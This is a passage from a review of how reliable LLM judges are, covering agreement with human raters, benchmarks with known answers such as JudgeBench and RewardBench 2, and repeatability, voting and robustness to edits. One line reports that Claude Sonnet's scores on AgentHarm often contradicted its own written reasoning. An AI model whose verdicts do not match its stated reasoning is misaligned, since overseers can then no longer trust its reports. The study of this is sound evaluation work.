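Some of this movement is noise. The judges ranked fifth to 16th on MT-Bench have kappas between 0.465 and 0.432. The study gives no confidence intervals, but with 2,391 comparisons each kappa has a standard error of at least 0.014, so the order within this group means little. Noise can't explain why Llama's kappa on JudgeBench was less than half of Minimax's. MT-Bench measures how well a judge predicts which chatbot answer people prefer, while JudgeBench measures how well it can tell which answer is correct, and a judge can be good at the first without being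 good at the second. Kappa on MT-Bench also barely improves between generations of models. From GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, it rose from 0.451 to 0.457, while kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.309 to 0.606.

The last two columns of the table compare repeatability with position bias. Norman and colleagues ran each item three to five times and measured agreement between the runs, where 1 means identical verdicts. They also showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first response's share of wins was from one half. Qwen 3 8B had the highest repeatability and also the largest position bias, with one position winning about 69% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the same combination in a milder form. Both models are used in production systems. A judge can be both repeatable and biased, just as a judge that passes everything is perfectly reliable, though Norman and colleagues call the combination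 a paradox.

The judges showed almost no preference for longer responses. The correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge, although the study used only one prompt and one measure of length.

All judges ran at temperature 0, which removes most randomness, so repeatability would probably be lower at default settings. The researchers also turned off or limited the built-in reasoning of models such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With reasoning on, these judges might do better.

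### Systems that are close in quality

Developers often use judges to choose between very similar systems, such as two versions of one model trained with different recipes. Studies that validate a judge usually compare systems that differ much more. The nine models in the trivia study, for example, ranged from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 Turbo.

Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, measured how well eight automatic evaluators, most of which use an LLM judge, agree with human rankings of models. They used Chatbot Arena's ranking as the human ranking and calculated Kendall's tau. Ignoring ties, tau is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. They then recalculated tau using only pairs whose scores differed by less than the gain recent papers typically report (0.5 points for MT-Bench and 2 points for the others).

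| Evaluator | Tau, all pairs | Tau, close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 0.869 | 0.196 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 0.319 |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 0.384 |
| MT-Bench | 0.788 | 0.349 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 0.207 |

A tau of 0.869 means that AlpacaEval and the human ranking put about 93% of pairs in the same order. A tau of 0.196 means that they do so for about 60% of pairs, while random ordering would give 50% on average.

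According to Xu and colleagues, more than 90% of recent papers on preference optimization, a way of training models on comparisons between responses, report only AlpacaEval results. A developer who keeps whichever recipe scores a point or two higher is choosing only slightly better than at random. The high correlation published for the benchmark does not show that such small differences are reliable, because it comes mostly from pairs that are easy to order.

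Some of the drop in agreement would occur even with a perfect judge, because the human ranking is also uncertain when two models are nearly equal. The low figures therefore don't prove that judges get worse when systems are similar, but they do show that a small gain in score is weak evidence that people would prefer the new model.

The benchmark's reference model adds to the problem. AlpacaEval scores a model by how often it beats one fixed opponent, so if that opponent beats two weak models every time, both score zero. Human votes against a single opponent have the same limitation. When Xu and colleagues ranked models by their human-judged wins against one opponent, tau with the full Chatbot Arena ranking was between 0.40 and 0.58. WildBench, which averages results against three opponents, had a tau of 0.455 on close pairs, while using any one of the three alone gave a tau no higher than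 zero. But using three opponents takes three times as many comparisons, and spreading a fixed number of comparisons over several opponents did not consistently help on AlpacaEval.

### Whether a judge can replace a human rater

High agreement with human raters shows that an LLM judge gives roughly the verdicts those raters would give on similar outputs. This is enough to predict what such people prefer, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are right on questions the raters can't answer themselves, or that the judge and the raters had the same reasons. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) reports that agreement among LLM judges can also come from a shared preference for surface features.

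Low agreement between an LLM judge and human raters is also hard to interpret, because the judge may be wrong, the raters may have been careless, or the question may have several good answers. Individual raters sometimes disagree with the majority, so there is no obvious level of agreement a judge must reach.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) replaces the score with a yes-or-no test of whether the judge represents a group of raters at least as well as the group's own members do. The test requires at least three raters and 50 to 100 items.

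The test leaves out one rater at a time. Suppose Ana and Ben pass an answer, Cara fails it, and the judge passes it. With Cara left out, the judge matches both remaining raters and Cara matches neither, so the judge does better. With Ana left out, the judge and Ana both match Ben and not Cara. This is a tie, which counts in favor of both. Over all items, each rater has two figures: how often the judge did at least as well as the rater, and how often the rater did at least as well as the judge. The judge beats the rater if a significance test supports:

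judge's share > rater's share − ε

The allowance ε reflects the lower cost of a judge compared with a human rater. A judge passes if it beats at least half of the raters after a correction for multiple tests.

Calderon and colleagues tested six LLMs, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one LLM passed with at least one prompt. This count is generous because six models and four prompting techniques give up to 24 attempts per dataset.

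The test also requires the same people to label every item, which is rare when crowdworkers each label only a few. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one at random with the judge's label, and checks how much agreement among the three labels changes. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. By default, a judge passes if there is good statistical evidence that disagreement rises by less than 10%.

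Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 LLMs and 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Of the 201 combinations of LLM and dataset, 35.3% passed with a standard prompt and 47.3% passed with the best prompt for each combination. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

The results depended heavily on the task. Every judge passed the test on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed it on a dataset about loneliness. Human raters agreed almost perfectly on the loneliness data, with an alpha of 0.90, but including an LLM among the three raters lowered alpha to 0.61 or less. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) had already found that every LLM it tested did poorly on some datasets, and concluded that developers need to check a judge against human raters on each new dataset.

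Omar and colleagues used one image dataset with known correct labels to check whether passing was related to accuracy. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person, eight passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

However, whether a judge passes depends on the raters it is compared with. If they barely agree, replacing one of them changes little, and in simulations even random labels began to pass once human alpha fell below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that level, which limits the test because choosing between outputs is one of the main uses of LLM judges. A judge can also pass without representing all the raters. When simulated raters formed a larger and a smaller group with different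 views, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed.

### When several ratings are defensible

Raters sometimes disagree because more than one rating is reasonable. For example, whether a joke is toxic may depend on who tells it, and an instruction to rate "toxicity" doesn't resolve this. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) show in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forcing raters to choose one label in such cases can make the wrong LLM judge look best.

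Suppose human raters and two LLM judges label 100 comments as toxic or harmless. The raters consider 40 clearly toxic, 40 clearly harmless, and 20 ambiguous, meaning either label is defensible. If they must choose one label, they call the ambiguous comments harmless. Judge A labels all 80 clear comments correctly but calls the 20 ambiguous ones toxic. Judge B calls the ambiguous ones harmless, but also calls 10 of the clearly toxic comments harmless.

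| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts matching the raters' single label | 80 | 90 |
| Verdicts the raters consider defensible | 100 | 90 |

Judge B scores higher on the usual measure, although all of its errors are on clear cases and judge A makes none there. Which judge is more useful depends on the purpose. If a moderator wants to remove everything that could reasonably count as toxic, judge A catches all 60 such comments and judge B catches 30. If the moderator wants to remove only clear cases, judge B makes fewer mistakes, missing 10 comments while judge A removes 20 too many. The single labels aren't enough to choose between the judges because they don't record which comments were ambiguous.

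Guerdan and colleagues describe the difference with the probability that a rater who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. In the example, the raters called 60 comments harmless and would have accepted "toxic" for 20 of them, so the probability is one third. For judge A it is zero. Among real judges rating the fluency of summaries, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.53, so judges differ in how they resolve ambiguity.

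In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine commercial LLMs, judges selected with the usual approach performed up to 31% worse than those selected with sets of acceptable labels. For summary fluency, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one standard measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many summaries were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo would have added 28 percentage points of error to that estimate. The existing datasets contained only single labels from people, so the experiments had to simulate which other labels the raters would have accepted, under a range of assumptions. The 31% figure is therefore not a measurement of real raters' behavior.

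The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" or "tie" option and tell raters exactly when to use it. Where that isn't possible, Guerdan and colleagues suggest asking raters to mark every label they find reasonable. This takes raters more effort, but a developer who already has single labels doesn't have to relabel everything. In their experiments, collecting both a single label and all reasonable labels for 100 items was enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete data.

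## Tests across many tasks with known answers

Human raters can't reliably label answers to questions they can't answer themselves, so researchers also test judges on items with a known correct verdict. The verdict is known either because the question has a checkable answer or because the researchers put a mistake in one of the responses. These tests cover many subjects, so they are the main evidence on whether a judge works well across subjects.

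### Turning breadth into a number

Suppose two judges grade four kinds of task, and neither judge's training included legal questions.

| Accuracy | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 82% | 94% |
| Math | 80% | 92% |
| Code | 78% | 90% |
| Legal questions | 80% | 44% |
| Average | 80% | 80% |
| Worst task | 78% | 44% |
| Spread (best minus worst) | 4 points | 50 points |

The averages are equal, but accuracy on the worst task and the spread across tasks show that only judge A is useful for legal questions. Accuracy on tasks absent from training is the best guide to how a judge will do on something new. Judge B's 44% on such a task is a bad sign, though a single unfamiliar task is weak evidence.

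An average also depends on how much weight each task gets. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) gives its six categories equal weight, although the largest has almost five times as many prompts as the smallest. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 79.5%, and LMUnit, a judge from Contextual AI built on Llama 3.1 70B, scored 80.5%. Weighting by the number of prompts would widen LMUnit's lead from one point to five, because LMUnit did better in the three largest categories. However, LMUnit's lowest category score was 48.8%, compared with 61.9% for Gemini.

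Measuring a judge's worst-task score, or the spread of its scores across tasks, requires many items per task. If a judge that is 80% accurate on every task were tested on ten tasks with 50 items each, its lowest task score would average about 71% and its highest about 89%, by chance alone.

Researchers test whether one benchmark predicts another by comparing how the two rank the same judges. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Norman and colleagues measured kappas for 21 judges. Ranking the judges by kappa gives a correlation of 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only 0.51 between JudgeBench and MT-Bench, partly because the MT-Bench scores are so close together. Still, a judge's rank on one test with fairly objective labels predicts its rank on another such test much better than it predicts the judge's agreement with people's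 preferences.

### Pairs with one correct response

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) uses difficult questions with known answers from exams, logic puzzles, and math and programming contests. GPT-4o answered each question several times, and the researchers kept the questions it got right on some attempts and wrong on others. They then paired a right answer with a wrong one, which gave 350 pairs: 154 on knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on math and 42 on coding. Because one model wrote both responses, a judge can't rely much on differences in style.

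The judge sees each pair in both orders. It gets credit if it picks the right response both times, or if it picks the right response once and calls a tie the other time. Under this rule, a judge that guesses at random each time scores about 25%, and one that always picks the first response scores zero. A judge can therefore score below 50% because it is inconsistent, even if it doesn't prefer wrong answers.

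In the original tests, GPT-4o scored 56.6% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 64.3%. The reasoning model o3-mini scored highest, at 80.9%. In the spring of 2026, Norman and colleagues measured 96.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 95.6% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 81.2% for GPT-5.4. Their test was easier because it used one judgment per pair, and GPT-4o scored 66.7% on it. As on MT-Bench, their accuracy figures seem to leave out some verdicts, such as ties. Even so, the best judges now get most of the benchmark right.

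A judge's accuracy also depends on which model wrote the answers. When Tan and colleagues built 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers instead, Claude's accuracy as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell from 56.6% to 53.9%, which put GPT-4o ahead.

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduces LLMBar, a set of 419 response pairs. In each pair, the correct choice is known because one response follows the instruction and the other doesn't. The researchers took 100 pairs from existing datasets and edited them until one response was clearly better. The other 319 are deliberately misleading. For many of these, the researchers found a similar instruction and used a good answer to it as the wrong response. If the original instruction asks for three fruits that aren't citrus, for example, the wrong response might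 be a polished list of citrus fruits.

Two experts would agree on 94% of the pairs, far more than on ordinary preference data. With a plain prompt, GPT-4 scored 93.5% on the natural pairs and 73.1% on the misleading ones. Telling it to prioritize whether an answer followed the instruction, and giving it a few other general rules, raised its score on the misleading pairs to 80.8%. The researchers had discarded misleading pairs that ChatGPT usually judged correctly, so these figures don't estimate how often a judge errs in normal use. In 2026, Yang and colleagues measured 90.0% for GLM-5.1, which suggests that newer judges are harder to mislead in this way.

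### Choosing the best of four

RewardBench 2 has 1,865 prompts, most of them from real users. It was designed for reward models, which give a response a numerical score, usually without an explanation, but it can also test LLM judges. In five of the six categories, the judge must pick the one good response out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

Each category has its own source of labels. For precise instructions such as "answer without the letter u", a program checked the responses. For math, Malik and colleagues found the most common of many answers, then checked every item by hand. For factuality, two LLMs had to agree on whether a response was accurate, so a mistake they both made could end up in the labels.

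The sixth category, ties, has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A judge should score every correct answer above every incorrect one and give the correct ones similar scores. Suppose it gives "red" 9, "green" 5 and "brown" 4. The order is right, but the judge loses part of the credit because the 4-point gap between the two correct answers is larger than the 1-point gap between "green" and "brown".

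*Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0% for a judge built on Qwen3.5-27B, and *CLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports 87.6% for Skywork-Reward-V2-8B, a small reward model. Some averages cover fewer categories. For example, *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) leaves out ties because its judges must choose a single best response.

Malik and colleagues found that models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The content is harder, but models must also choose among four responses instead of two. In *CLM-as-a-Judge*, Qwen3-32B scored 86.8% on RewardBench and 73.2% on RewardBench 2, but 82.7% when the RewardBench 2 items were presented as pairs, so the four-response format accounted for most of its drop.

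### Checking answers, steps and tool calls

A verifier must decide whether a single answer is correct, with no second response to compare it with. It can check the final answer or every step. Suppose a model works out 12 × 15 as "12 × 10 = 110, 12 × 5 = 70, total 180". The final answer is correct, so the solution passes an answer check, but it should fail a step check because both multiplications are wrong. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites the benchmarks *VerifyBench* (2025), for checking answers against a reference, and *ProcessBench* (2024), for finding errors in mathematical reasoning.

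In *SLMJury*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) tested 16 small judges of up to 14 billion parameters on answer checking. The judges graded 64,824 responses from eight datasets, and saw the question and reference answer with each one. Microsoft's Phi-4 did best, with 89.6%. The top judges scored 92% to 97% on math but only 76% to 80% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense. The math scores are less impressive than they look, because a judge that passed every response on GSM8K, one of the math datasets, would have been about 89% accurate. The two models that wrote the responses were right 95.5% and 82.5% of the time on that dataset.

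The same judge can also do well on many tasks or only a few, depending on its settings. On WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to, Qwen3-4B scored 71.4% when limited to ten tokens (word fragments) and 94.6% when allowed to reason at length. But on math, 8 of the 13 judges tested both ways did better with the short limit.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) extended this kind of testing to agents, which have to call the right software tools with the right inputs in the right order. The benchmark has 3,808 artificial tasks from 15 business domains. Each task has a correct sequence of tool calls and three versions of the request, from easy to hard. Five models attempted the tasks. A program compared their calls with the correct sequence and scored the choice of tools, inputs, order, and coverage of the request, each from 0 to 1. Six LLM judges then scored the same four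 aspects as 0, 0.5 or 1, once with the correct sequence in the prompt and once without. A judge's alignment is 100% minus its average distance from the program's scores.

Without the correct sequence, the six judges had similar alignments. On Llama 3.3 70B's attempts at the hard version, they ranged from 83.3% to 84.6%. Verma and colleagues conclude that the difficulty of the task limits alignment even for stronger judges. The measure may also partly explain the similarity, because a judge that gave full marks to everything would have an alignment equal to the model's average score from the program, and judges were instructed to give full marks by default. Changing the default to 0.5 raised alignment by at most 1 point for the three strongest models, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest.

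Labels produced by a program can also be wrong. One person checked 120 of the hard tasks and agreed with 92.7% of the program's scores overall, but with only 82.5% of its scores for inputs, because the program penalized extra inputs that were valid. Among the judges, QwQ-32B's scores were closest to the program's, while GPT-OSS-120B's were closest to the human annotator's.

Researchers can get labels for code by running it. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, had LLM judges assess software fixes that had already passed or failed tests. The judges were more likely to accept a failed fix when a more capable agent had written it, even after controlling for the task. A judge's accuracy on a fixed benchmark can therefore overstate its actual accuracy as the models it grades improve.

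### What reference answers add

A judge with a reference answer can compare a response to it instead of working out the solution. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a benchmark on second-language teaching, DeepSeek V3.2 with a reference in its prompt agreed most closely with human raters, at a kappa of 0.746. In *AgentJudgeBench*, giving QwQ-32B the correct sequence raised its alignment from 69.7% to 77.2% on the hard tasks attempted by SmolLM3-3B, the weakest model.

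Having the judge write its own reference helps less. A judge that doesn't know the answer can't write a correct reference. Self-written references raised GPT-4's average on LLMBar from 83.7% to 85.2%. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o improved from 50.9% to 56.6% with a prompt that asked for its own answer first, though that prompt also asked it to analyze both responses.

References can also make a judge too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared an LLM judge with people on GPT-4o's answers to legal questions, using official answers as references. The judge and the people agreed 88.3% of the time. The judge failed 15% of the answers that people accepted, but passed only 3% of those they rejected. Some of the answers the judge failed were correct but less specific than the reference.

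Verma and colleagues found that giving the judges the correct sequence lowered alignment by an average of 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4. They suggest that these judges penalized sequences that did the same job in a different order. But the program also compared the order with the reference, so strictness alone shouldn't cause disagreement. The scoring scale may explain the drop. If four of five calls are in the right place, the program gives 0.8 for order, so a lenient judge that gives 1 is closer to the program's score than a strict judge that gives 0.5.

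The same study tested what happens when the reference is wrong, by giving two judges the correct sequence for a different task. These are the results for hard tasks attempted by Llama 3.3 70B:

| Alignment | Correct reference | Wrong reference | No reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.9% | 78.9% | 84.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 84.6% | 84.6% | 84.4% |

Gemini may have graded more strictly whenever the prompt contained a reference, regardless of its content. Verma and colleagues take its result as proof that it anchors on whatever reference it receives. That seems less likely, because a judge that compared tool calls with another task's reference should have failed nearly all of them, and its alignment would have fallen sharply. The size of the effect is also unclear, because the paper's main results give 82.2% for Gemini and 87.5% for QwQ-32B with the correct reference. If those figures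 are right, the wrong reference lowered each judge's alignment by about three points.

### Whether fine-tuned judges generalize

Developers often build judges by fine-tuning a model on examples of judging, as with Auto-J and Prometheus. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) argue in *CompassJudger-2* that such judges tend to be narrow and that more varied training data can fix this. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on several kinds of judging data, keeping only examples with correct verdicts, and compared the resulting models with other judges on four benchmarks.

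| Judge | RewardBench | RMB | JudgerBenchV2 | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before fine-tuning | 79.7 | 69.0 | 57.1 | 23.2 |
| RISE-Judge 7B | 88.2 | 72.6 | 46.1 | 40.5 |
| CompassJudger-2 7B | 91.0 | 73.9 | 60.5 | 63.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, before fine-tuning | 85.6 | 75.0 | 63.0 | 59.8 |
| CompassJudger-2 32B | 92.6 | 73.0 | 62.2 | 65.5 |
| Skywork-Critic 70B | 93.3 | 65.5 | 52.4 | 50.7 |

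Skywork-Critic had the best score on RewardBench but was well behind on the other three benchmarks, which is typical of a narrow judge. The smaller CompassJudger-2 scored higher than its starting model on all four benchmarks, with a 40-point gain on JudgeBench. The larger one scored higher than its starting model on two and slightly lower on the other two, so fine-tuning added much less to a model that was already a decent judge.

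These results don't show how CompassJudger-2 would do on an unfamiliar kind of task. Its training data included verdicts on answers to MMLU, and JudgeBench's knowledge questions come from MMLU-Pro, which is partly a filtered version of MMLU. JudgerBenchV2 is the developers' own benchmark, and its labels are the majority verdicts of three LLMs. DeepSeek-V3, one of the three, unsurprisingly had the highest score on it.

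Other studies have found that fine-tuned judges generalize badly. Tan and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Huang and colleagues on these judges' trouble with unfamiliar tasks, and the JudgeBench results agree with it. Auto-J scored 36.6%, the 7-billion-parameter Prometheus 2 scored 34.9%, and PandaLM, another early judge, scored 13.1%. In *AgentJudgeBench*, Prometheus 2's alignment was 20 to 30 points below that of the six general-purpose judges, and its agreement with them was close to chance. It had been trained on written responses, not tool calls. More recently, *Skill-RM* reported that Rubric-RM-8B scored 80.6% on RM-Bench, which tests for subtle errors and bias toward style, but 44.4% on JudgeBench.

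Many of these judges are built on small, old models, so their low scores don't prove that fine-tuning did harm. It is fairer to compare each judge with the same model before fine-tuning. Skywork's judge based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.4% on JudgeBench, against 40.9% for Llama 3.1 8B itself. The evidence supports fine-tuning as a way to make a small model a better judge, but a high score on a familiar benchmark is weak evidence that the judge will do well on a new task.

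### Whether a judge must be able to solve the task

If judging requires solving, a judge can't be trusted on questions it can't solve itself. Tan and colleagues tested this by having four models both answer the JudgeBench questions and judge pairs of answers to them. Overall, the models were about as accurate at solving as at judging. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64.6% of the questions and judged 64.3% of the pairs correctly, while GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly.

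The averages hide large differences between subjects. GPT-4o's accuracy on math was 58.9% when solving and 75.0% when judging, while Claude's accuracy on coding was 88.1% when solving and only 64.3% when judging. A judge can sometimes spot a bad step in a proof it couldn't have written, but it may miss a bug in a program it could have written, because some bugs are hard to see by reading. Li likewise found that the relationship between a judge's errors and how solvable the tasks were was positive in some domains and negative in others.

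Small verifiers also show that solving isn't strictly necessary. A Skywork reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B scored 62.3% on JudgeBench, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, even though GPT-4o, a much stronger model, wrote the answers. (Reward models have an advantage on this benchmark, because they score each response separately and so can't contradict themselves when the order changes.)

Being able to solve the task isn't sufficient either. Aruta, Improta and colleagues (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, had models translate English requirements into logical formulas. Six LLM judges then decided whether each translation meant the same as a reference formula, and two experts labeled 599 of the translations. The oldest of these three judges agreed best with the experts:

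| Judge | Kappa with experts |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.16 |

GPT-5.4 was also the best translator when given a few examples, so lack of skill wasn't the problem. Both GPT models kept rejecting translations that only renamed something, such as "patient_discharged" for "discharged", although they were instructed to accept these. On audited items where both rejected a translation that Llama accepted, the experts agreed with Llama 160 times and with the GPT models 26 times. The sample was chosen to include many items on which the judges disagreed, so the kappas would probably be higher on ordinary items.

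A judge's ability to solve the task matters most when it has no reference answer. The same Llama came 20th of 21 on JudgeBench in Norman and colleagues' tests, where it had to work out which answer was right. Here it had a reference answer and mainly needed to apply a rule about what counts as equivalent.

### How far checkable tasks represent open-ended ones

Scores on known-answer tests predict how well models perform in some practical uses. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven other benchmarks. The quality of the models' picks correlated at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. But six of the seven benchmarks had checkable answers, so the result is weak evidence about essays or advice.

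Laddha and colleagues tested the same judges on tasks with checkable answers and on MT-Bench conversations. Phi-4 was the best at checking answers but ninth at scoring conversations, where its scores had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the reference scores. Phi-4-Reasoning ranked first on the conversations, with a correlation of 0.57. The exact order is uncertain because there were only 80 conversations and the reference scores came from two large models instead of people. The judges also had reference answers for the checkable tasks but not for the conversations, which could explain some of the change in ranking.

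Even when a task has a definite outcome, that outcome may not capture every quality of the work. Li compared two customer-service agents on tasks where success meant leaving the company's database in the correct state. One agent scored nine points higher, but one of the judges preferred the other because it penalized a habit in how the higher-scoring agent worked. If customers would also mind the habit, the judge's preference reflects a flaw that the database check doesn't measure.

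## Experiments on consistency: repeating, reordering and rewording

A judge's verdict on an answer can change because its output is partly random, because something irrelevant in the prompt changed, or because a developer replaced the model. To separate these causes, researchers rerun the judge on the same input, change the input in ways that shouldn't matter, or give the same input to another judge. Most of these experiments don't require knowing the right verdict, which makes them inexpensive.

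### Judging the same input again

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models as judges three times each, with the same prompt and settings. On SummaC, a set of news summaries, the judges decided whether each summary was consistent with its article. On MT-Bench they chose between two conversations. Here is each judge's agreement with itself, measured with Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement):

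| Judge | SummaC | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen3, the most repeatable of the three, gave the same verdict all three times on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons.

The obvious remedy is to turn off random sampling. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried this on SummaC and compared the balanced accuracy with that of a single run and a majority vote:

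| Judge | Single run (average) | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

They conclude that turning sampling off makes judges less accurate, but the evidence is weak because the drops of 0.2 to 0.7 points are no larger than the standard deviation between single runs. A developer who turns sampling off does clearly lose the gain from voting, since voting can't help if every run gives the same answer.

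Runs of a cloud-hosted model may differ even when the settings are fixed. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, fixed the version of four judge models, set the temperature to 0, and ran each judge ten times on Google's cloud platform. The judges compared answers from ten models with those of a reference model, on 500 prompts from Arena-Hard and 805 from AlpacaEval 2. The flip rate is the probability that two runs give different verdicts on the same comparison.

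| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The flips were concentrated in a few comparisons. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times on 87.5% of comparisons. On the other 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

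A judge can produce different text from the same prompt even at temperature 0, where the model always chooses the most probable next token, because calculations on a shared server can differ slightly. Computers round sums, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on how many requests the server is processing at once. Some models use only part of the network for each token, and other users' requests can affect which part. Providers also spread requests over different hardware. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny numerical difference can change which one the model chooses, and the rest of the judge's reasoning may then differ.

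Ayyagari took these explanations from earlier work and did not test which of them caused the flips. Ayyagari also did not prevent the platform from reusing stored responses, so the true flip rates could be higher. Such reuse may partly explain Haiku's very low rate.

The flips affected rankings less than their frequency might suggest. Gemini's top five contained the same models in all ten runs, because random flips largely cancel out over hundreds of prompts. Sonnet 4.5 was less stable, and its top three on Arena-Hard differed in more than half of the pairs of runs. The limited number of prompts created more uncertainty than the judge's randomness. Even if Gemini had been perfectly repeatable, six of the nine pairs of neighboring models on Arena-Hard would have been too close to separate.

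### How much majority voting helps

Suppose a judge is right 70% of the time and its runs are independent. With three runs, the majority is right if all three are right (0.7³ = 34.3%) or exactly two are (3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%), so it is right 78.4% of the time. The error rate falls from 30% with one run to 21.6% with three and about 10% with nine.

Real runs aren't independent. Yang and colleagues had judges vote repeatedly on LLMBar and measured how strongly the errors were correlated from run to run. The correlation was 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. They also used a formula for the accuracy of correlated votes, which came within two percentage points of the actual results. Applied to the 70% judge, it gives:

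| Runs | Majority right, independent runs | Majority right, correlation of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 70.6% |
| 9 | 90.1% | 70.7% |

In *Rating Roulette*, the DeepSeek judge's balanced accuracy was about 70% on a single run. If errors had been independent across runs and equally likely on every summary, combining three runs would have raised it to about 78%, but it rose only to 72.3%. Measuring the correlation between runs' errors on a small sample shows whether extra runs are worth paying for.

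### Changing the format, wording and length

The Judge Reliability Harness is open-source software from RAND, an American research nonprofit, that tests how judges respond to edited inputs. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that change a response's spacing or indentation, paraphrase it, or make it longer or shorter without changing its content. None of these edits should change the verdict. Another test rewrites the response to reverse the correct verdict. The harness also submits unchanged copies and can create examples for each level of a scoring scale.

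The researchers tested four judges on four benchmarks. PERSUADE contains student essays scored from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS ask for a verdict on whether a response is unsafe, and AgentHarm does the same for records of agents carrying out tasks. GPT-4o mini made most of the edits and Gemini 3 Pro checked them. Each figure is the share of verdicts that matched the expected one, averaged over the tests:

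| Judge | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 52.6% | 73.9% | 78.8% | 90.6% |
| GPT-4o | 48.4% | 62.3% | 70.0% | 90.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.2% | 62.3% | 63.5% | 81.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 37.3% | 60.5% | 69.4% | 81.3% |

Llama 4 Maverick did best overall, at about a twentieth of Sonnet 4.5's cost per point of accuracy. On AgentHarm, the researchers replaced Sonnet with Opus because Sonnet's scores often contradicted its written reasoning. Opus missed 5 of the 16 violations the harness inserted into the records, while the other judges missed 2 each.

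Dev and colleagues conclude that formatting changes cause more trouble than paraphrasing. Their scores for individual tests, averaged over the judges, only partly support this:

| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged copies | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Spacing and indentation (three tests) | 35.0–52.5% | 50.0–61.7% | 72.5–82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
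| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Correct verdict reversed | not tested | 63.3% | 50.0% |

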